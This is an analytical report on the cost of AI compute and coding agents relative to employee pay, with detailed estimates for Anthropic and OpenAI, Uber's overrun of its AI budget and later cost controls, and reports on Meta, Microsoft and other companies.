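Epoch AI's 2024 study of training costs put R&D staff at a large share of the cost of developing a model. Across Anthropic as a whole, however, compute already cost much more than employees in 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the company's compute costs that year at $433 million. Its revenue was $41 million, and its employee costs were more than twice that. If employee costs were between two and three times revenue, Anthropic spent between 3.5 and 5.3 times as much on compute as on employees. Because sales were so low, most of that compute was probably used for research and training.

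So Anthropic's ratio was much the same in 2023 as in 2026, although its annualized compute spending had grown about ninetyfold. Pay kept up because Anthropic hired quickly and spent more per employee. Its headcount grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its employee costs in the third quarter of 2026 were 3.5 times those of a year earlier.

That may not continue. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend about $448 billion on its existing commitments before the end of 2030, mostly on infrastructure. If 80% of that is for compute, Anthropic would spend about $84 billion a year on compute, or 12 times the annual rate of its employee costs in the third quarter of 2026. It would have to pay its staff about $14 billion a year, twice as much as now, to keep the ratio near 6. Much of the new compute will presumably serve customers, so the ratio for research alone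 could rise more slowly.

### Claude use inside Anthropic

Anthropic also reported a comparison similar to Catanzaro's. In April 2026, the month of the Axios article, the value of its employees' use of Claude first exceeded their pay, excluding stock. By September, the value of this use was more than 250 times its January value. Neely (2026) points out in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that these values are at list prices, which Anthropic doesn't pay for its own model.

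Anthropic's actual cost was probably much lower. In the first half of 2026, it spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers who paid $16.3 billion, or at most about 18 cents per dollar. Employee costs, excluding stock, averaged about $200 million a month in the third quarter. If $200 million worth of Claude at list prices cost Anthropic the same proportion, the compute cost less than $37 million. By that measure, employees still cost more than five times as much as the Claude they used when the two lines crossed.

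The cost could have overtaken pay later in the year, since use was growing fast. It's also unclear how much of this use Anthropic counts as R&D compute. The same Claude model, on the same chips, may serve both engineers writing training software, which is research, and salespeople drafting emails, which isn't.

As with the chips Nvidia keeps for itself, the list price is the right price to use only if a customer would otherwise have bought the compute at that price. That may sometimes be true, because Anthropic was so short of compute in the third quarter that it bought half of its compute on expensive short-term contracts.

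### OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put OpenAI's revenue at roughly $6.5 million per employee. If annual revenue was around $30 billion at the time, OpenAI had about 4,600 employees, and it has probably hired more since.

Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. At that rate, spending of $50 billion in 2026 implies about $17 billion in 2025, enough to pay 13,000 people at Anthropic's figure of $1.3 million per person. OpenAI probably had far fewer employees than that, so it probably spent more on compute than on pay in 2025.

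For 2026, the table divides the $50 billion by employee costs in two assumed cases, a small staff at Anthropic's cost per person and a larger, more expensive staff.

| Assumed staff | Assumed cost per employee | Employee costs | Ratio for all compute | Ratio if half the compute is for R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1.3 million | $6.5 billion | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| 8,000 | $2 million | $16 billion | 3.1 | 1.6 |

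The share of compute that goes to R&D is the weakest assumption. ChatGPT has very many users, many of whom pay nothing, so OpenAI may well use more than half of its compute to serve them. If R&D took only a quarter, the two ratios would be 1.9 and 0.8. At 0.8, OpenAI's research compute would cost less than its staff, but that ratio combines a high estimate of pay with a low estimate of research compute, and it counts everyone's pay rather than just the researchers'.

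## Uber: a year's AI budget spent in four months

Uber, the ride-hailing and delivery company, had used up its AI budget for all of 2026 by April, which made it the year's most discussed example of runaway AI costs. The overrun came from tools that help its engineers write code, so Uber was paying to run language models, not to train them. It hasn't published the size of the budget or the bill. Even an estimate that is probably several times too high comes to about 3.5% of Uber's research and development spending. Nothing published shows that Uber's AI cost more than its engineers.

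### From leaderboards to a spending cap

Most of the overrun came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An engineer describes a change, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Uber wanted its engineers to use such tools as much as possible. The Information, which broke the story, describes it as one of several companies that encouraged this, with internal "leader boards" ranking the engineers who used the most AI. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, says that Uber's leaderboard ranked teams. Either way, people could move up by using more AI, even if it produced nothing useful. This is an example of tokenmaxxing, which means encouraging staff to use as many tokens as possible in the belief that usage shows productivity.

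Cost was already a worry at Uber in early March. *How Uber uses AI for development* (Orosz, 2026), a write-up of a talk by two of Uber's engineering leaders, listed growing concern about token costs among the problems with the new tools. According to *Inside the Software Factory*, a profile of Uber by the software vendor Port, the company's AI-related costs had risen sixfold between 2024 and March 2026.

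In April, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already" and that he was "back to the drawing board". The article said this had happened a few months into 2026. The more exact "four months" appears in Market Briefs' *Uber Torches Entire 2026 AI Budget on Claude Code in Four Months* (2026), published on 17 April, only three and a half months into the year. A colleague of Naga's later recalled that the interview took place in the "middle of March or something". The date affects how wrong the forecast was, because using up a year's budget in four months means spending three times as fast as planned, while doing so in two and a half months means spending nearly five times as fast.

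That colleague was Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, who discussed AI costs on a podcast in May. The transcript is in Masters of Scale's *Uber’s swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*. Macdonald said he had heard impressive statistics, such as 25% of code changes coming from Claude Code, and then asked senior engineering leaders how many shelved projects had gone ahead as a result. "That link is not there yet", he said. He thought Uber might be shipping more, but found it hard to connect the statistics to 25% more useful features for customers. He added that the link might become clearer over the coming quarters and years.

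The Information reported the interview under the headline "Uber COO Says AI Lacks ROI" (return on investment). The headline goes further than Macdonald, who said he couldn't yet measure the return. The programmer Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, tracked down the segment and also thought the headlines made far too much of it.

In June, Uber confirmed that it had capped spending on AI coding tools. *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026) reported a separate limit for each tool of $1,500 per employee per month. The cap covers only agentic coding software, such as Claude Code and Cursor. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask to exceed the limit. By late August, Uber's AI costs were falling, according to Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026).

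### What the budget covered

Reports disagree about which budget ran out. The Information and Lung call it Uber's AI budget. Angelo calls it the budget for AI coding tools, and Global News' *AI tokens are catching some companies by surprise* calls it the "AI coding budget". Tech Brew calls it the "entire token budget", while Quartz, citing Business Insider, says it was the budget for Claude Code alone. Naga's quoted words don't make clear which budget it was.

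The budget seems most likely to have covered only AI coding tools. Uber has long used machine learning around the clock in thousands of cities to match riders with drivers and forecast demand. If the budget had included those systems, a few months of Claude Code would probably not have used it up. It may have covered only Claude Code, but The Information blamed AI coding tools in general and Claude Code in particular.

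Uber's use of its entire AI budget is less significant if that budget was narrow. A company can quickly spend a small budget line for a new tool without noticeably affecting its total costs.

### Where the repeated figures come from

The number of engineers at Uber is unconfirmed. Many articles say 5,000, including one by IET, which mentions a "5,000-strong engineering team" in a sentence that credits The Information. Orosz, who worked at Uber for four years, puts its whole tech function at almost 3,000 people. Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026), written for investors, give percentages of engineers but not the total. The calculations below mostly use 5,000 because it gives a larger bill.

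The share of Uber engineers using Claude Code rose from 32% in December to 63% in February. The common claim that it jumped from 32% to 84% mixes two measures, because 84% is the share of developers who count as users of agentic coding with any tool, including people who mainly use agents inside a code editor. Uber's developer platform team supplied these figures to Orosz, who published them on 12 March in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?* (Orosz, 2026). Quartz, citing Forbes, reports that Claude Code use went from about a third in February to 84% in March, which puts the December figure in the wrong month and mixes the same two measures. Another figure, 95%, is the share of engineers who use any AI coding tool at least once a month.

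The claim that AI use costs $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer is the hardest to trace. Market Briefs published it on 17 April as the range for engineers in general and gave no source. Quartz, citing Forbes, later reported that a typical engineer costs $150 to $250 a month and that only the heaviest users reach $500 to $2,000. The second version is more plausible, but its lower range may not be specific to Uber, because Anthropic's documentation gives the same range as the average per developer across all companies that use Claude Code.

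Anthropic also writes that 90% of users stay below $30 per active day. Someone who spent $30 on each of 21 working days would reach $630 a month, so $500 to $2,000 is believable for roughly the top tenth of users but would be very high as a company-wide average. Spending can be much higher for short periods. According to Quartz, Naga used $1,200 worth of tokens in two hours during a demonstration.

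### The bill compared with pay

Suppose that Uber has 5,000 engineers and that every one of them costs $2,000 a month in tokens. The bill is then $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. Uber's R&D expense in 2025 was $3.4 billion, so the bill would be about 3.5% of it. Other assumptions give these results:

| Assumption | Engineers | Tokens per engineer per month | Annual bill | Share of 2025 R&D expense |
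|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the top of the typical range | 5,000 | $250 | $15 million | 0.4% |
| Everyone a very heavy user, smaller staff | 3,000 | $2,000 | $72 million | 2.1% |
| Everyone a very heavy user | 5,000 | $2,000 | $120 million | 3.5% |
| Everyone at the cap on two tools | 5,000 | $3,000 | $180 million | 5.3% |

The real bill in early 2026 was probably closer to the first row than to the last.

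R&D expense includes more than pay, so it also helps to compare token costs with one engineer's pay. Willison cites median pay of $330,000 a year for Uber's software engineers in the United States, from the salary site Levels.fyi. At $2,000 a month, tokens cost $24,000 a year, or 7% of that. An engineer who reached the cap on two tools every month would use $36,000 of tokens a year, or 11%. The token bill would have to be $27,500 a month to match the engineer's pay. In countries with lower pay, a smaller bill would match it, but that would still take very heavy use.

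Uber's quarterly accounts allow a rough check that doesn't depend on the number of engineers. According to Angelo, R&D expense was $951 million in the first quarter of 2026, nearly 17% more than a year earlier, an increase of about $138 million. If Uber counts the AI tools as R&D and none of its other R&D costs fell, spending on the tools grew by at most $138 million, or about 15% of the quarter's R&D expense. The actual growth must have been smaller, because Uber told investors that it had also invested more in technology headcount.

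Uber does face a trade-off between tokens and staff, though. Macdonald said that the company would have to start discussing the cost of tokens "versus headcount". Dolphin Research, in notes on Uber's May earnings call, writes that the company had raised its planned AI spending for the year and offset the increase with slower headcount growth. The $120 million in the third row would pay about 360 engineers at $330,000 each. Hiring fewer people to buy more tokens would raise Uber's compute-to-pay ratio, but from a starting point of a few percent.

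Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on what the tokens produce. At $2,000 a month, the tools pay for themselves if they save a $330,000 engineer 7% of the working week, or about three hours. At $250 a month, 22 minutes is enough. The saving has to be net of the time spent checking the agent's code, and the engineer has to use the saved time for something Uber wants. These thresholds are low, and good engineers with good tools would probably meet them. But Macdonald complained that he couldn't point to the extra features, and Uber's published figures do little to identify them.

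The published figures on AI coding at Uber mostly measure how much engineers use the tools and how much code the tools produce. In May, Uber told investors that it was seeing "meaningful productivity gains", citing the fact that 95% of its engineers use the tools and that agents write more than 10% of its code autonomously. Tech Newsday's *Uber’s AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026) reports that AI generates nearly 70% of Uber's code. The two shares are compatible because the larger one includes code that a person and a tool produced together. Orosz first reported that AI wrote 31% of Uber's code, then corrected the figure because it came from a bug in one of the tools. None of these numbers gives the cost of a finished feature, with or without AI.

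### Why the forecast failed

Companies usually buy software for a fixed fee per user, so the finance department estimates the cost by multiplying the fee by the number of employees who need the product. The estimate is wrong only if the number of users is wrong, because an employee who opens the program twice as often adds no cost.

Under usage-based pricing, a company pays for the tokens it consumes:

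token bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

All of these can grow at once, and tokens per task grow faster than steps because the agent keeps rereading its record. In the example below, users, tasks and steps are all 50% higher than planned. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and a million tokens cost $2. The example leaves out the small cost of writing tokens.

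| | Planned | Actual | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 times |
| Tasks per user per month | 100 | 150 | 1.5 times |
| Steps per task | 20 | 30 | 1.5 times |
| Tokens read per task | 420,000 | 930,000 | 2.2 times |
| Monthly bill at a fixed fee of $84 per user | $168,000 | $252,000 | 1.5 times |
| Monthly bill for tokens | $168,000 | $837,000 | 5 times |

The two plans start at the same price. With the fixed fee, the company goes 50% over budget. With tokens, it spends the year's budget in less than two and a half months, although no single assumption was badly wrong. Discounts for recently processed text would help only a little. If those tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, both token bills would be much lower, but the second would still be 4.2 times the first.

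Uber's use of AI grew in much the same way. The share of engineers using Claude Code nearly doubled in two months, and the leaderboards encouraged them to use it more. Orosz describes many Uber engineers running several agents in parallel. Anthropic estimates that a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session, so an engineer can multiply spending without changing the number of users in the forecast.

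Willison finds the overrun unsurprising for a simpler reason. He thinks Claude Code only became really good in November 2025, so a budget set that year could easily have missed the demand. With 5,000 engineers, a forecast that 32% of them would use Claude Code at $150 a month each comes to $2.9 million for the year. If 63% use it at about $230 a month each, that money is gone in four months. Both monthly costs are within Anthropic's ordinary range. Uber may have budgeted far more than this, but a company could get the same headline with ordinary use and a small budget.

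A change in Anthropic's pricing may have contributed. According to PYMNTS's *Rising AI Adoption Is Driving Up Enterprise Costs*, large customers used to pay up to $200 per user per month for a set amount of discounted use, and now pay a smaller fee plus the cost of what they use. A consultant who negotiates software contracts expected the change to double or triple the cost of heavy users. A fixed price can be far lower than the value of the tokens used. In 30 days, Willison used $2,180 worth of tokens on two personal subscriptions that cost $200 in total.

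Anthropic dates the change to November 2025, but existing customers moved to the new terms only when they renewed. Uber's contract isn't public, so it's unclear whether the new prices applied before the budget ran out. The price increases that came with new Anthropic and OpenAI models in the second half of April were too late to explain why the budget ran out.

An average cost per user is also a poor basis for a budget when a few people account for much of the spending. Suppose that 500 of Uber's 5,000 engineers each use $2,000 worth of tokens a month and the other 4,500 each use $200. The heavy users are a tenth of the engineers but generate more than half of the $1.9 million monthly bill. If another 500 engineers start using as much as they do, the bill rises by 47% even though the number of users stays the same.

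The cap only partly addresses this. If each heavy user in that example relied on one tool, the $1,500 cap would cut the monthly bill by $250,000, or 13%. But it wouldn't affect an engineer who split the same $2,000 evenly between two tools.

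## Uber: how the company steadied its AI spending

Uber's AI bill stopped growing around April 2026 and stayed roughly flat through August, although several times as many employees were using AI tools by then. Uber held spending down mainly by making each use of a model cheaper. Its evidence for the savings is fairly good, but it has published no dollar totals, and its figures measure activity, such as requests and sessions, much better than finished work.

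The fullest account is *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026), posted on Uber's engineering blog on 27 August. Medisetty is a senior engineer who leads much of Uber's work on AI coding tools.

### The cost equation

Medisetty breaks Uber's spending on agents into six terms:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

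The table explains each term, with invented values for one month.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use agents | 3,000 | 3,000 users |
| Sessions per user | Separate conversations with an agent | 40 | 120,000 sessions |
| Turns per session | Messages from the user, each followed by the agent's work | 5 | 600,000 turns |
| Requests per turn | Times the agent calls the model during that work | 10 | 6 million requests |
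| Tokens per request | Text the model reads and writes each time | 100,000 | 600 billion tokens |
| Price per token | Average price after discounts | $1 per million | $600,000 |

These values come to $200 per user, $5 per session and $100 per 1,000 requests.

Uber wants the first two terms to grow, because that means more employees are using agents more often. It tries to reduce the other four. Since the terms multiply, cutting each of those four by 20% would reduce the bill by 59%, so Uber could have 2.4 times as many users for the same money.

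Medisetty writes that Uber can measure and improve each term separately, but a change to one often affects another. A model at half the price saves nothing if it needs twice as many requests. An agent that starts with less background information uses fewer tokens per request, but it may need extra requests to find what is missing.

### What happened to the bill

Between February and mid-August, the number of employees using agents each week grew sevenfold and weekly requests grew 9.4 times, so requests per user rose by about a third. Medisetty writes that total spending has "relatively stabilized since April". According to the text description of the post's chart, costs "increased overall" from February to August, so most of the rise presumably came before April.

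By April, Uber was spending on AI at least three times as fast as planned, so even if spending rose no further, the year's total would be at least three times the original budget.

Uber also tracked the costs of a single model, so that switching models wouldn't affect the result. That model's cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak, which Axios dates to April, and its cost per session fell 52% from its peak in June. In the example above, 1,000 requests would go from $100 to about $66, and a session from $5 to $2.40.

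Measuring from a peak makes both improvements look larger. If the cost per request had risen by 20% between February and April, the net fall since February would be only 21%. Uber's session data starts at the end of May, so there is no earlier figure to compare with June.

The cost per session fell more than the cost per request, so the average number of requests per session must also have fallen, by about a quarter or more if both figures run to the same date. Agents may have needed fewer steps to do the same work. People and automated systems may also have started more small sessions, which would lower the average cost per session without making any job cheaper.

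The 34% saving would offset only a 1.5-fold increase in requests, which is too little to explain the flat bill. If requests grew at a steady rate from February to mid-August, they increased about 4.5-fold after mid-April, so the average cost per request had to fall by 78% to keep the bill flat. On those assumptions, most of the saving came from sending work to cheaper models, which the single-model figures don't cover.

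### Cheaper models for some of the work

Uber chooses models for its automated agents by testing them on its own work. One of these agents, uReview, checks every pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). Uber collected real pull requests with known bugs and tried ten configurations on them. For each configuration, it measured the cost per review and F1, an accuracy score that is high only if the agent finds most of the real bugs and raises few false alarms. Uber looked for configurations that no other beat on both cost and accuracy. Medisetty reports that switching models made reviews much cheaper and more accurate.

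In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz gives prices from the chart of these tests. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, cost at most $0.30 per review. Frontier models, the most capable ones from leading AI companies, cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Orosz thinks moving some tasks to open-weight models was probably Uber's biggest single saving, which fits the estimate above.

A more expensive review can be better value. An engineer paid $330,000 a year costs about $2.75 a minute, so the $2.20 difference between the models that cost $0.30 and $2.50 per review is worth 48 seconds of the engineer's time. If the more expensive model saved a minute per review by raising fewer false alarms, it would cost less overall, so Uber needs to test accuracy as well as cost.

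Uber also changed the default model for subagents, which a main agent starts for smaller jobs. The main agent plans the work and checks the results with a strong model, while the subagents use a cheaper one unless the engineer chooses otherwise. If subagents used half of all tokens and their model cost a fifth as much as the main one, the bill would fall by 40%. Medisetty considers this the more effective of Uber's two default model settings, and its effect is growing as more sessions use subagents.

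### Fewer tokens per job

Uber's tools now compact a conversation automatically at 400,000 tokens, even if the model can read a million. Compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, which limits how much an agent rereads in long sessions. The engineer can keep working in the same session afterward, although Axios calls this a cap on sessions.

Suppose each request adds 10,000 tokens and a summary takes up 20,000. Over 100 requests, the model reads about 50 million tokens without compaction and about 20 million with it. But the summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

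Uber also sets reasoning effort to medium by default. This setting affects how many intermediate tokens a model writes before it answers, and providers charge several times as much for tokens a model writes as for tokens it reads. Medisetty thinks medium effort is a good balance for many tasks, but gives no figure for the saving.

Tool descriptions were another large cost. Agents often connect to other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which an agent normally loads a description of every available tool at the start of a session. At Uber, with more than 100 tools installed, the descriptions added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens, and the agent resent them as the session went on. An agent that sent 60,000 tokens of descriptions with each of 50 requests would send 3 million in total, mostly for tools it never used. Uber's agents can now search a catalog and load only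 the descriptions they need, or run a tool with a typed command.

An agent can also use typed commands to combine several steps in one short program. When querying a database, it used to submit the query, check several times whether the result was ready and then fetch it, using the model at every step. Now a program does all of this and returns only a summary to the model.

Uber ran five queries with both the old method and the new one. The simplest took 903 tokens with the old method and 402 with the new one. A query for 50 rows of a very wide table went from 1.4 million tokens to 900 because the model no longer read the table. That saving disappears if the model needs to read the data, so the simple query is a better guide to everyday work.

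Agents at Uber spend most of their turns looking for information. To shorten the search, the company built a database that any agent can query. It contains 24 million linked items, including services, teams, incidents and design documents. In one comparison, an agent with this database found the right data in 38 seconds. An agent using the same model without the database took 20 minutes and wrongly concluded that the data was unavailable. Uber chose this single example, but it shows how better information can lower the cost per completed task by preventing failed attempts as well as saving tokens.

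### How long to store a conversation

Providers let customers cache a conversation so that later requests can reuse it at a tenth of the normal input price. Storing it costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and 2 times for an hour. If the cached copy expires before the next turn, the customer has to pay to store it again.

Suppose a session has five turns, and let one unit be the normal cost of reading the conversation once. For simplicity, assume that the conversation stays the same length, the model reads it once per turn, and each reuse restarts the timer.

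If the engineer pauses for ten minutes between turns, a five-minute copy expires every time, so the session costs 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 units. A one-hour copy lasts throughout and costs 2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.4 units. If every pause is shorter than five minutes, the five-minute copy also lasts and costs 1.25 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.65 units.

| Pauses between the five turns | No cache | Five-minute cache | One-hour cache |
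|---|---|---|---|
| All under five minutes | 5 | 1.65 | 2.4 |
| One of ten minutes, the rest under five | 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| All ten minutes | 5 | 6.25 | 2.4 |

The one-hour cache is cheaper than the five-minute cache if there is even one long pause, and with four long pauses the five-minute cache costs more than no cache. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, processing a 200,000-token conversation once without a cache costs $1, so over five turns with ten-minute pauses the one-hour cache would save $3.85 compared with the five-minute cache.

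Engineers often leave a session idle for more than five minutes, so Uber switched its interactive tools to the one-hour cache. It kept the five-minute cache for subagents, which do short jobs without waiting for a person.

### Cost displays and the spending cap

Engineers at Uber now see a session's running cost in the window where they work. A dashboard also checks their past sessions for 16 wasteful patterns, such as using an expensive model for simple work or returning to a session after its cache has expired. In one example from the post, 433 sessions cost $4,162, or nearly $10 each. The dashboard identified possible savings of $1,214, or 29%.

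Uber sets an expected level of spending for each engineer across all interactive tools. Engineers get a Slack message at 50%, 80% and 100% of that level and need a manager's approval to move to a higher one. Medisetty writes that Uber chose this system "to avoid imposing strict caps", but in June the company had confirmed a monthly cap of $1,500 per tool.

Uber may have replaced the separate limits with a shared one over the summer, which would stop an engineer from getting around the cap by using two tools. The system may also have always been fairly flexible, since employees could ask to exceed the June cap too. Medisetty doesn't explain what happens when an engineer reaches 100% and the manager refuses to approve more.

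Naga, Uber's chief technology officer, also played down limits, writing on X on 5 August that "we're coming to the end of the so-called tokenmaxxing era" and that Uber had controlled costs through better engineering, "not because we've restricted access". But the cost per session peaked in June, the month Uber confirmed the cap. Some engineers probably spent less because they had a limit or didn't want to ask a manager for more. The published figures don't separate these savings from those due to caching and shorter prompts.

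Naga wrote that one might expect costs to rise with adoption but that Uber had "seen the opposite". Naga seems to have meant the cost per token, since Uber's finance chief described total AI spending as stable on the same day. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Naga didn't disclose whether Uber was using more or less computing than earlier in the year. Naga also gave a lower figure for user growth, fourfold rather than sevenfold, perhaps because it covered only frontier AI tools.

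### The cost of finished work

The cost per session can fall without making finished work cheaper. Suppose a code change took four sessions at $5 each in June and eight at $2.40 each in August. The cost per session fell 52%, but the token cost of the change fell only 4%, from $20 to $19.20. If the engineer also spent more time supervising the extra sessions, the change cost more in total than before.

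Uber tracks better measures for its automated agents, including the cost per alert handled and the cost per merged pull request (a change that becomes part of the company's code). It also monitors quality, for example by counting how often engineers later undo a change. The post includes results of this kind only for code review, although Medisetty writes that quality held steady or improved overall.

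Even a low cost per merged change wouldn't show that Uber's customers benefit. Agents now produce more than 70% of the company's pull requests, but some of those changes may be routine maintenance or features that few people use. Macdonald, the chief operating officer, asked in May whether AI was leading to more useful features. The August post doesn't show whether it was.

### What Uber told investors

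Uber's statements to investors support the claim that its AI spending leveled off. In Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks*, published on 5 August 2026, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy wrote that the cost per token had fallen over several months while adoption kept rising, which kept "overall AI spend broadly stable". Companies can face lawsuits for misleading investors, so this carries more weight than the same claim on an engineering blog, but "broadly stable" could still include some growth. Krishnamurthy also wrote that Uber was hiring less than planned, partly because AI had made its staff more productive.

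Krishnamurthy also said that day, in Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that nearly all of Uber's engineers were using AI coding tools and that code output per engineer had doubled on the measure Uber then used. Krishnamurthy added that there was "a lot more nuance to this" and that Uber didn't want to get ahead of itself.

If the doubling is real, an engineer who costs $330,000 a year and uses $24,000 worth of tokens would produce twice as much code for 7% more money, so each unit of code would cost 46% less. The gain would be large even if half of the extra code were useless. But agents tend to write a lot of code, so the amount is a poor measure of how much Uber needed.

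On 2 September, Uber announced that it would cut about 10% of its staff. In *Building a simpler, faster Uber*, a message to employees, chief executive Khosrowshahi (2026) blamed too many management layers, overlapping teams and unclear responsibilities, and didn't list AI among the reasons. On 14 September, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Uber’s CEO says cutting 3,300 corporate jobs could help lower the price* that Khosrowshahi credited AI with part of a productivity "tailwind" at the company. AI may have made the cuts easier, but these statements don't show that it caused them.

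The cuts do raise Uber's compute-to-pay ratio, by 11% if payroll falls by 10% and AI spending stays flat.

Uber reported its third-quarter results on 4 November. Revenue rose 10% from a year earlier to $14.8 billion, and operating income rose 30% to $1.4 billion. Two summaries, secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026) and FinancialContent's *Uber (NYSE:UBER) posts Q3 2026 sales in line with estimates* (2026), contain nothing about spending on AI tools. Even at $120 million a year, probably too high an estimate for early 2026, the tools would cost $30 million a quarter, or about 2% of operating income. The bill could therefore have risen or fallen by half since August without noticeably changing Uber's profits.

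## AFP's report: companies that balked at their AI bills

At the end of May 2026, the news agency AFP reported that companies were rethinking their use of AI because it had become expensive. AI companies had rarely raised the price of an existing model, but many bills had risen sharply because customers were using far more tokens and many no longer paid a fixed monthly fee. Companies mostly responded by capping spending and using cheaper models, but total spending on AI kept growing.

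AFP's Thomas Urbain wrote the article, which several outlets carried. eNCA titled it *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills*, and Dawn ran it on 31 May 2026 as *Expensive AI binge leaves companies balking at soaring bills*. Urbain explains that investors had covered part of the cost of AI while its developers competed for customers. Kevin Simback of the startup incubator Delphi Labs calls this the era of "subsidized intelligence". By May, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to make money. Customers had also moved from chatbots to agents, which can use dozens of times as many tokens per task as a simple chat message. Chips and data centers were too scarce to meet the demand.

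The subsidy explanation fits some customers better than others. Anthropic's gross margin was about 40% in 2025, by the figures Epoch AI used, so the average customer was already paying more than the cost of inference, and investors were paying mainly for research. But someone who used thousands of dollars' worth of tokens on a $200 plan may well have been getting them below cost.

Urbain describes companies switching to open-weight models, using smaller models built for one industry, or splitting a large task and giving each piece to the cheapest model that can handle it. Adrian Balfour of the consultancy Enverso told AFP that the price could fall from $15 per million tokens to about five cents. According to the consulting firm Bain & Company, the phone company AT&T was using 8 billion tokens a day when it split tasks by having large agents pass work to small specialized models, and it reported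 a 90% cost reduction.

The version of AFP's article that eNCA published cites Uber's chief operating officer but doesn't mention Catanzaro. Only an analyst, Jack Gold, compares AI costs with pay in the article, and he doesn't name a company. Fortune (2026) linked Catanzaro to Uber on 17 June, when it put his sentence next to Uber's spending cap and Bain's figures on token use as an example of AI "still costing more than human labor".

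### Meta, Microsoft and the half-billion-dollar month

Some of the spending was deliberate waste. Gergely Orosz describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce using tokens needlessly because their employers treated AI use as a target. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, encouraged such targets in March, when he said he would be alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia profits when people use more tokens. Even so, Huang's figure is only half of the engineer's pay.

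Meta had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and one employee built a dashboard that ranked the heaviest AI users. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user used 281 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Meta told Fortune that the employee took the dashboard down voluntarily. The total had reached 73.7 trillion tokens by then, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes.

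At $5 per million tokens, the input price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the top user's tokens would cost $1.4 million. That is probably several times too high, because agents mostly reread text, which is billed at a tenth of the normal price. If 90% of the tokens were reread text, 9% new input and 1% output, the average price would be $1.15 per million. The top user's tokens would then cost about $320,000, still more than almost anyone earns in a month.

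On the same assumptions, 73.7 trillion tokens a month would cost Meta about $1 billion a year. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Meta at 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business, or $1.4 billion to $2.3 billion a year based on Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion. Both estimates are roughly consistent with a memo to about 6,000 employees in which Meta warned that internal AI use was on track to cost billions in 2026. If Meta has about 80,000 employees, $2 billion is $25,000 per person, well below an engineer's pay.

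Urbain cites a different memo, in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in April, "Nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them." Bosworth was objecting to waste, and the published passages don't set a budget. According to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*, Meta plans to introduce token budgets in 2027, has built a dashboard to track spending and wants staff to use its own coding assistant instead of Claude. However, Gizmodo, citing Wired, reports that Meta was encouraging employees to try Hatch, an unreleased agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools.

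Microsoft opened Claude Code to its developers in December 2025 and began withdrawing it in May. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs begin to bite as agents may increase token demand* reports that Microsoft planned to move the developers to its own coding agent, Copilot CLI, by 30 June, and that the company said it wanted to consolidate on its own tools. The deadline coincided with the end of Microsoft's fiscal year, which suggests that cost played a part, and The Verge, which broke the story, reported that it did.

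Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, went much further, presenting the withdrawal as a sign that AI costs more than employees, but a canceled license can't establish that. The Next Web's *The tokenmaxxing era is over. Now companies are ‘tokenminimizing’* reports that some Microsoft engineers were using $500 to $2,000 worth of Claude Code tokens a month. Other outlets gave the same range for Uber, so it may be a general estimate that writers have applied to different companies. Even if the range is right, that amount is a small part of what a software engineer costs.

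The largest figure, half a billion dollars in a month, also has the weakest source. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, an unnamed consultant says that an unnamed client spent that much because it hadn't set limits on employees' Claude licenses. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, so this client would have provided 13% of a month's revenue. That is at least two and a half times the share that Huang and colleagues estimate for Meta, whose staff were competing to use tokens. To reach the total, 100,000 employees would each have to spend $5,000 in a month.

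The story could be true of a very large company with automated agents running out of control, but more likely someone confused a month with a year, or a forecast with a bill. Bove (2026), in *By every measure, U.S. companies are winning on AI adoption*, repeated the amount a few days later without mentioning the consultant or the month.

Better-documented cases involve much smaller sums. 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive* draws on leaked chats, emails and dashboards from companies including Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon. In one case, AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month, about 3% of the half billion in the Axios story.

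| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
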